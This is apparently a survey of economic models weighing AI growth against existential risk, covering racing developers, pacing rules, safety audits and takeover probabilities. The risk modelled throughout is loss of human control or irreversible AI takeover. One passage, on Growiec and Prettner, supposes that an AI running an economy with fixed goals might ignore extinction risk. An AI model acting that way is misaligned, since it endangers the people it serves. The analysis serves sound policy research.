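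Modellers may also leave out a global AI disaster because none has happened, so they have no past cases from which to estimate its hazard rate. But these models already contain other numbers that nobody can measure. Davidson's plausible range for the gap runs from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. A modeller could also let users choose the hazard rate, and reporting results for several values would be more informative than fixing it at zero.

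A stronger version of the argument is that a modeller would have to guess more than a single number. The hazard might depend on the speed of progress, the level of capability or the amount of safety research, and each choice would lead to different advice about how fast to go. The guess could then determine the advice, while the detailed equations for compute would make that advice look better supported than it was.

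The difficulty of solving the equations is a good reason to leave out rivals but a weaker reason to leave out a hazard. Each rival would need its own plan and would have to respond to everyone else's. Including cumulative hazard in GATE would add an eighth quantity to the existing seven, but the model would still have only one planner.

### What race models could use

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model does not specify how long a unit of time is. Takeoff models include dates, so they can be used to judge whether a six-month pause would be long compared with the takeoff it is meant to interrupt.

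Growth and takeoff models also start from measurable quantities. A leading AI chip of the time performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs $30,000 to $40,000, which gives GATE its starting value of about 10^18 operations a year per dollar. Studies cited by Erdil and colleagues suggest that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result roughly once a year. Nobody has comparable measurements of enmity or the weight of capability in the 2013 race model.

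In a takeoff, a developer with better AI does faster research, so a small lead can grow, whereas the 2013 model keeps capability fixed. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE describes a similar feedback loop through the economy, in which automation raises output and provides more money for AI. If rivals' investments drove these loops, the reward for being slightly ahead would change as AI improved.

The predicted dates can still shift by years when data or assumptions are revised. Davidson's report gave 2043 as the median year for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group's own forecast moved later. With median inputs, its *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, in January 2027, whereas its new model predicts one in December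 2031. About two of the five years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point, partly because the earlier model didn't account for diminishing returns.

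## Growth models in which one decision-maker weighs growth against disaster

Some growth models include a disaster, and in most of them a planner decides how fast to grow or how much to spend on safety. The probability of disaster then depends on the planner's choices, but no rival influences it. Economists use these models to work out how much risk is worth accepting.

### When to stop using a dangerous AI

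In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones considers an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g but has a hazard rate δ of killing everyone. A planner chooses the number of years, T, that people use the AI. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

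To compare growth with danger, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple, v, of a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Using the AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as the loss, δv, is smaller than the gain, g. The planner therefore stops when

v = g/δ.

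As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

Suppose the AI raises growth (g) to 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and the hazard rate (δ) is 1 percent a year. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner uses the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If the hazard rate is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner never uses the AI. Jones says he made up both hazard rates, and nobody knows the real one well enough to tell 1 percent from 2.

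### How quickly extra consumption loses value

The time v takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. The table shows the planner's choice when the hazard rate is 1 percent.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Probability of extinction |
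|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 now and stays below 7 however rich people become, so a planner will not risk much to raise it further. At γ = 1, well-being is 6 plus the logarithm of c and has no upper limit.

Jones favors values of γ above 1, as most economists do. If γ is 1 or less, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

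A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreement between people. Jones points out that people who consume little would be more willing to gamble on AI. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 instead of 6. That person would want to use the AI even at a hazard rate of 2 percent, while the average American would not.

### When AI also lengthens lives

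In a second model, Jones treats the AI as a one-time gamble that either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth and perhaps also lowers mortality. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner adds up everyone's well-being over time and discounts later years. Jones's formula gives these totals at γ = 2, on a scale where one year at today's consumption is worth 6.

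| Outcome | Total well-being | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| 10 percent growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10 percent growth, mortality halved | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 467 | 30% |

The gamble on 10 percent growth is worthwhile if the probability of survival is above about 95 percent (325/342). Infinite consumption adds little to the value of the gamble because well-being has a ceiling. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Even at γ = 3, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

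Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of disaster. When Jones lowers the discount rate at γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent if the only benefit is infinite consumption, since more is at stake. If the benefits also include halved mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Much of that increase comes from population growth, because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

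These limits assume that the planner must gamble now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose that waiting ten years would make the AI completely safe. Under his formula with γ = 2, waiting for infinite consumption and halved mortality is worth about 437, so the planner would gamble immediately only if the risk were below about 6 percent, compared with 30 percent without the option to wait.

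### Paying to reduce the risk

A planner can also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

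For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire 1 percent risk. A program that removed only a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person, or $500 a year over two decades. The case for spending 5 percent of GDP therefore depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove, which is much harder to estimate than the value of a life.

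### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones's planner can avoid all danger by leaving the AI off. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, where keeping technology at its current level is also dangerous. The paper distinguishes state risk, which comes from being at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from advancing to a new one.

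With state risk, going faster means spending less time at each level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year and takes 40 years to pass through. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 18 percent. Doubling the speed lowers that to about 10 percent. If progress stops partway through, the hazard continues and a disaster is eventually certain. The same is true at any speed if no safer stage lies ahead.

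Trammell and Aschenbrenner then explain why a safer stage might lie ahead even if every new technology is dangerous. A planner chooses the share x of potential consumption that people enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. With technology at level A, the hazard rate is proportional to

A^α x^β,

where α measures how much danger technology adds and β how much restraint helps. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society can reduce the danger by devoting all its new wealth to safety, without consuming less than before.

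A poor society accepts the risk because it badly needs the consumption. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the hazard rate never falls fast enough, and disaster is eventually certain.

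In their example γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The probability that no disaster ever happens is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years would skip a cumulative hazard of 0.011 and raise that probability to about 66 percent. If the jump itself carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of disaster, it would increase the total risk.

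### Danger from the advance itself

With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on how the hazard rate changes with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, as in Jones's first model, so only the number of steps matters. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and halves the time each step takes, which doubles the cumulative hazard.

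A planner may respond to faster progress by demanding more safety. Once a society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk in their model as long as ζ is below

1 + β/(γ − 1),

which is 5 with the values in the example. Before that point, ζ has to be below 1. In the example, society makes no sacrifices for another 25 years, so the stricter condition is the one that applies today.

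Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that the same safety effort protects against every experiment under way at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does work this way, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high." However, according to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, there can be a safest speed, above which going faster increases the risk. The safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

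### Objections to the case for speed

The argument about state risk assumes that all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how it fails when safety measures don't speed up too. In their example, the hazard rate at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve at a fixed pace. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a disaster is certain. Faster AI development resembles this example if safety research can't speed up with it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

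The Kuznets curve also requires a planner who keeps sacrificing a larger share of potential consumption. In the example, the share that people enjoy eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, halving about every 58 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they stress that their result is not an argument against regulation.

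*Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection to the 2020 version of the paper. In that version, consumption caused the danger, so a society could become safer by consuming less. Thorstad argued that technology is the more plausible cause, in which case wealth is no strong reason to expect safety. The newer model makes technology dangerous in itself, but it still assumes that a society can contain the danger by giving up consumption.

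A more basic problem is that rival countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are, as one commenter argued in a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. If so, wealth doesn't reliably lead to safety, because a richer country also has more to lose by falling behind.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider an AI decision-maker running an economy in which growth gradually endangers people. They expect the AI to take account of a known extinction risk. But if its goals become fixed before anyone realizes that higher consumption is dangerous, it may underestimate the risk and take no precautions.

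### Firms that ignore part of the damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) compares a planner with ordinary firms. Firms in many sectors decide whether to adopt a technology that raises productivity but might do harm through misuse, and society learns about the danger over time. The paper finds that gradual adoption is best, usually slow at first and then faster.

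If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth makes slower adoption better. This is probably because a more productive technology also does more harm when it goes wrong, so it is worth learning more before the economy depends on it.

Firms that don't bear all the damage from a technology adopt it inefficiently. Suppose that adopting the technology is worth 10 to a firm and causes expected damage of 15, of which the firm bears 5. The firm adopts, and society loses 5. The firm would adopt even if it had no competitors, because its incentive doesn't come from a prize for finishing first. Making the firm pay for all the damage would solve this problem, but it would not solve the problem in a race.

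Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a rule treating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. If firms ignore damage of 2 in one sector and 10 in another, a tax of 6 on both discourages use too much in the safer sector and too little in the more dangerous one.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a regulator limits how fast use of a technology can expand, and adjusts the limit as it learns about the technology's dangers. Such limits still work well when the extra time also allows for safety research or new laws, and when harm is harder to contain at a larger scale. They are time-consistent, meaning that the regulator has no reason to abandon the plan later. Sticking to the plan is easier for a regulator that controls all use of the technology than for one whose developers face rivals abroad.

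### The best timing for people alive today

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, has also studied the planner's problem. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die and a successful superintelligence might greatly postpone those deaths.

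The simplest version of the calculation counts expected years of life. Suppose people would live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it were developed without disaster. Developing it would then increase their expected years as long as the probability of disaster was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom also includes discounting, changes in the quality of life and the possibility that extra years lose value, and finds that high risks are still often worth accepting.

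He concludes that in many cases the best strategy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. At Jones's mortality rate, existing people have roughly a 1 percent chance of dying during a year's pause, before they can benefit. If safety work on the finished system cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points in the first year, two in the second and half a point in the third, a pause of about two years would be best.

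When outcomes are judged by expected years of life, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Many people who might consider the first would find the second abhorrent. Jones raises a related concern about his own model, in which a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

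Bostrom's analysis also leaves out the value of people who might live in the future. He writes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this and other factors would matter to an overall judgment. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

A planner can pause just before deployment, but if a developer in a race did the same, it would give rivals time to catch up when the prize was closest.

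### What a planner would accept and what rivals would do

Jones's first model shows how far the two can differ if two countries use the AI. Suppose that γ is 2, that each country gets 10 percent growth from its own use of the AI, and that each country's use adds a hazard of 1 percent a year for both. A planner choosing for both would face a 2 percent hazard rate in return for 10 percent growth. The planner would leave the AI off, because g/δ would be 5, which is less than the v of 6.

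Each country acting alone counts only the effects of its own AI use, which adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. Its g/δ is therefore 10, and it uses the AI for 4.5 years. The cumulative hazard from both countries is 0.09, so the probability of disaster is about 9 percent. Expected well-being in each country falls from 6 to 5.8. At γ = 1, each country would use the AI for 40 years and the probability of disaster would be 55 percent, although the planner would still choose zero years.

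Jones's 33 percent is a planner's risk, a judgment about what would be worth accepting rather than a forecast. The 15 percent risk in the two-developer race is an equilibrium risk, which is a prediction of what competitors would do. It doesn't mean the developers find that risk acceptable, since both would prefer a mutual pause. The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, which extends Jones's work, calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if!"

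Rivals can also take less risk than a planner would. Suppose each country's use of the AI adds 4 percentage points to its own growth and 6 to the other's, because discoveries spread, and adds a hazard of 0.7 percent for both. For a country acting alone, g/δ is 5.7, so it leaves the AI off. For a planner, the ratio is 7.1, so both countries would use the AI for about a year and a half and accept a 2 percent risk. Competition can therefore lead to too much danger or too little progress, depending on how much of the harm and benefit each developer ignores.

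The Kuznets curve could still hold under rivalry in a weaker form. In the first two-country example, competition delays caution but doesn't prevent it. Each country stops once it is 57 percent richer, because its citizens then have too much to lose. But if the country that continued longest could dominate the other, both might continue even then.

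## Putting a race inside a takeoff model

Jones's models of growth and disaster don't include competition between developers, and the 2013 race model has no growth. A model that combined the two approaches would need a hazard rate for a disaster that ends growth, and that rate would depend on how capable AI is, how fast it is advancing and how much people know about making it safe. Developers would choose their own speed, with something to gain by winning and something to lose in a disaster, and their choices would have to form an equilibrium.

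| Model | Rivals choose how to compete | AI speeds up its own development | A disaster can happen | Output pays for more AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Jones, on when to stop | No | No | Yes | No |
| GATE | No | Through investment | No | Yes |
| Gan, on prizes and shared hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

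*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* comes closest of the five to having every feature. It is a November 2026 working paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and he says he checked all the output. Three companion papers apply the same takeoff model to other questions.

### Compute and capability

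In the model, each developer's computing power, K, doubles every six months. The developer spends a share x of it on capability research and a share s on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5.

Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. The function φ(F) measures how much AI helps with research and rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. At what Gan calls full speed, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

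A developer that cuts its research share loses less time than one might expect, because its compute keeps growing and it reaches the later stages with more of it. The length of the takeoff in months, T, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × (0.5/x)^0.5.

Cutting the research share from 50 percent to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22, and cutting it to 5 percent lengthens the takeoff to 33 months.

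### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The disaster is a loss of human control over AI. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having an AI of capability F in use. It builds up with every month spent at that level. The second is the step hazard, the danger of training a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar distinction between state risk and transition risk.

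S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. At the usual safety share, a month of research adds 0.086 to S, which lowers every later hazard by 8.3 percent. A year of research lowers them by 64 percent.

Slowing down therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level, but also that they spend longer exposed to the state hazard there. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single regulated developer, a month's pause at the start of the takeoff removes about 0.119 from the cumulative hazard still to come and adds only 0.002 during the wait. This assumes that development then continues as it would have without the pause. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the AI in use is so dangerous and so little of the takeoff remains to be made safer.

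At full speed, the hazard rate rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A whole month at the final rate would mean a 70 percent probability of disaster. Gan assumes that the danger ends when F reaches 1, for instance because an AI that people still control could help align its successors.

### Where the 18 months and the 75 percent come from

The main inputs come from a blog post of August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Shortly before, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The group had also published Plan A, which, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The August post considers what the United States could do by itself, and offers four options:

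- a temporary pause in capability research, with all compute serving customers;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research;
- a rule that only AI trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research;
- a limit on the risk each company creates, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish the safety research. A regulator would then not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, because a company that used this compute for capability research would be funding discoveries its competitors could use.

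The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best if the assessors are competent, because it slows companies down only when that lowers the risk. A fixed compute share adds time mostly early in the takeoff, but the group thinks extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Under the fourth option, however, companies would press the assessors to call their AI safe, and a government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked.

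To illustrate the fourth option, the post supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the limit could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or about 1 percent a month for each of three companies over 18 months.

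Gan scales the hazard so that full speed gives a 75 percent probability of disaster. He uses the 40 percent figure to set how productive safety research is. To do this, he treats it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which computing power also stands still. Waiting through that pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, and the new safety knowledge reduces the rest from 1.386 to 0.493, for a total of 0.511. The early pause is Gan's own interpretation, whereas the AI Futures Project's limit would slow companies mainly near the end.

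### What a month's delay costs a developer

Three developers each choose a research share once, at the start, and keep it throughout. A developer's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, so e^(−H) is the probability that no disaster happens. The discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent a month. B is what every surviving developer keeps, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning the prize. A disaster at any developer wipes out the payoffs of all three. The payoffs do not include harm to anyone else.

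A developer's chance of winning depends on when it and its rivals finish. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive the contest is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

Suppose that B is 1 and Π is 3, as in his baseline. A developer with a one-in-three chance at the prize has an expected payoff of 2 if there is no disaster. Finishing a month later lowers that chance to about 31.7 percent, which reduces the expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Discounting reduces it by another 0.25 percent. The developer will therefore accept the delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 2.75 percentage points. But each developer's AI accounts for only a third of the hazard,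 so if a month's delay by one developer lowers the hazard by 2.75 points, the same delay by all of them would lower it by about 8.3 points.

Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. For N developers it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here 50 percent. Under a common rule, all developers finish a month later together, so nobody's chance of winning changes and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The hurdle is then only r, or 0.25 percent a month.

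### Racing and a common rule

Once developers have slowed down a great deal, another month of delay removes less hazard because less remains. Developers slow down until one more month is worth no more than their hurdle. The table gives the results from Gan's model, and the 37 months come from his formula for the length of the takeoff.

| What developers take into account | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff | Probability of disaster |
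|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing, each counting all the harm it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under a common rule, the takeoff lasts almost six years and developers spend almost nothing on making AI more capable. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of disaster falls only to 47 percent. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Most of the benefit of the common rule therefore depends on foreign developers slowing down too.

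The common rule is the one best for the developers, who lose little by waiting. Since the hurdle alone determines the outcome, the same table shows what more impatient developers would choose. If their discount rate were 9 percent a year instead of 3, their hurdle would be 0.75 percent a month, and even a common rule would leave a 12 percent risk.

### Is the prize or the hazard externality to blame?

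The race differs from the common rule because of two forces, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. Gan removes them one at a time.

If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so the contest seems to explain 63 of the 69 points removed, or 91 percent. If developers first had to count all the harm they cause, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only the last 27 points, or 39 percent. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

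The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in it to give up the same chance at the prize. Removing either force therefore helps a great deal, but in this model, making developers fully liable for the harm to their rivals would leave much more risk than removing the reward for finishing first.

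The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of disaster at full speed, the estimate that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the probability from 25 to 4 percent. The contest explains 69 percent of this gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. When AI is less dangerous, a smaller prize is enough to make developers race, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause on average.

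### More developers, and restraint by one of them

If four or five developers raced, they would spend 95 percent of their compute on research, the most the model allows. The takeoff would last about 15 months, and the probability of disaster would be 81 percent. A single developer would have no rival to beat and nobody else's losses to ignore, so it would face the same hurdle as under a common rule.

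In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own compute, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model split a fixed pool of resources. Gan also assumes that adding developers doesn't increase the total hazard at a given speed, because each developer's AI then carries a smaller share of it. If each AI carries a fixed hazard instead, developers can become slightly more careful once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises with each developer added, up to the five he considers.

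Restraint by one developer achieves little. If one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the share a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of disaster then falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. The other two slow down a little because each now has an almost even chance at the prize, so it has more to lose in a disaster and slightly less to gain from extra speed. The restrained developer has almost no chance at the prize and could do better by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not last.

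### If developers published everything

Gan finds that if every developer published its capability discoveries immediately, developers would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also make every developer's AI more capable and more dangerous, so each would share in all the danger its own research created. This would remove the hazard externality too.

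Real open-source releases are a much weaker form of sharing. A company that releases a model six months after building it has a six-month head start and can keep its best methods secret. Foreign developers can also use whatever it publishes. The danger in the race model comes from misaligned AI, so the result leaves out the harm that people could do with published capabilities. The result is best understood as explaining why secrecy rewards speed.

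### Safety audits and the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its AI, have an internal team make sure these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit speed, although its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

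In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because it leaves every developer's hurdle at 8.3 percent a month. The Accord could still make AI safer at any given speed. To estimate how much, Gan raises the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety.

| Safety share | Research share in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
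| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Racing developers respond to the extra safety by spending more on research, at the expense of their customers. They do the same if safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research adds 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to their original speed, but they go faster, so it falls only to 66 percent.

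The conclusion that the Accord won't affect speed follows almost directly from how Gan represents it. An auditor could slow a company down by finding a problem that delays a release, and a board committee could do so by stopping a training run. Regular meetings might also help companies see whether their rivals were holding back, which pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The developers in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole takeoff, so they can't respond to such information.

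A real limit on speed might also conflict with competition law, because it would require competitors to agree on how much research to do. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the Accord's standard-setting meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

### Which probabilities does the model produce?

Gan scales the hazard so that the race carries a 75 percent risk, so this figure is not a prediction. He then assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research and finds the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. Assuming a research share of 25 percent instead gives a κ of 0.061 and a risk of 66 percent, while a share of 75 percent gives a κ of 0.082 and a risk of 79 percent. The data would fit all three assumptions equally well, because Gan uses no data on how much a head start is worth.

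With κ fixed, the model produces new probabilities, such as the 53 percent for two developers. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's gains instead of half, the risk with three developers would be 49 percent. These probabilities follow from the assumptions, and they show how the risk changes with the rules and the competitors.

The risk under a common rule is endogenous in the same sense, and it changes surprisingly little with the assumed danger. When the full-speed risk falls from 75 to 25 percent, the risk under the rule falls only from 5.8 to 3.8 percent, because the developers respond to the lower danger by finishing in about 48 months instead of 69.

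The result is much more sensitive to how much people can learn about safety. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month throughout the takeoff. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, AI is about five times less dangerous than it would be without that knowledge, and by the end of a 69-month takeoff, about 380 times. The only evidence for this rate of learning is one illustrative judgment about what a year's delay might achieve. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and they would go as fast as they could even under a common rule.

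### Cases the model cannot fit

For some inputs, such as a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. Packing the same 75 percent risk into nine months makes each month much more dangerous, so slowing down adds more risk through longer exposure. At full speed, learning during a month of delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard in an 18-month takeoff and 11.0 in a nine-month one, but the extra exposure adds back 2.6 and 6.4 points respectively. The net benefit of delay in the shorter takeoff is so small that developers go either much faster than Gan assumed or much slower.

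This case is plausible, since Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this part of the takeoff range from 9 to 18 months. If he keeps κ at 0.075 for a nine-month takeoff, the developers race at the highest speed the model allows and the risk is 77 percent. The contest still rewards speed, but the assumed research share is wrong. In a 36-month takeoff, the original assumption works again, and a common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent.

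The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. A month's delay then removes so little hazard that discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers above a 50 percent research share. AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent for a disaster in surveys. The risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than that, but anyone who puts it at 10 percent can't use this model to work out how much the prize matters.

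A fit can also be impossible if safety research is too unproductive or if almost all of the hazard comes from having AI in use. Where a fit exists, Gan checks by computer that no developer gains by changing its research share, but he does not prove that the equilibrium is unique.

### Constant speed and fixed safety effort

Developers in the race can't start quickly and slow down later, even though three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months. They also can't spend more on safety. Gan fixes the safety share because the payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so a developer free to choose the share would move compute from customers to safety researchers. The race therefore omits the choice that most race models are about, which is how much safety to give up for speed.

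Gan's paper on risk ceilings shows how much these restrictions matter. It has one developer and no race, but the same takeoff and hazard. All the slower paths in the table take 30 months.

| Path | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 75% |
| Constant research share of 7.7%, safety share of 5% | 47% |
| Research compute goes to safety for 12 months, then full-speed development | 15% |
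| All compute goes to safety for 12 months, then all that development doesn't need | 2% |

On the last path, compute quadruples during the year of safety research. The developer can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute and spend the rest on safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. Customers lose less in a version with 7.5 months of safety research first, which deprives them of 4.1 percent of five years' services and leaves an 8 percent risk.

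The common rule takes 69 months because it holds safety research at 5 percent of compute, so even in Gan's own model, that figure is not the time needed to make AI safe. Developers that could agree on safety spending as well as speed might get a lower risk in less than half the time.

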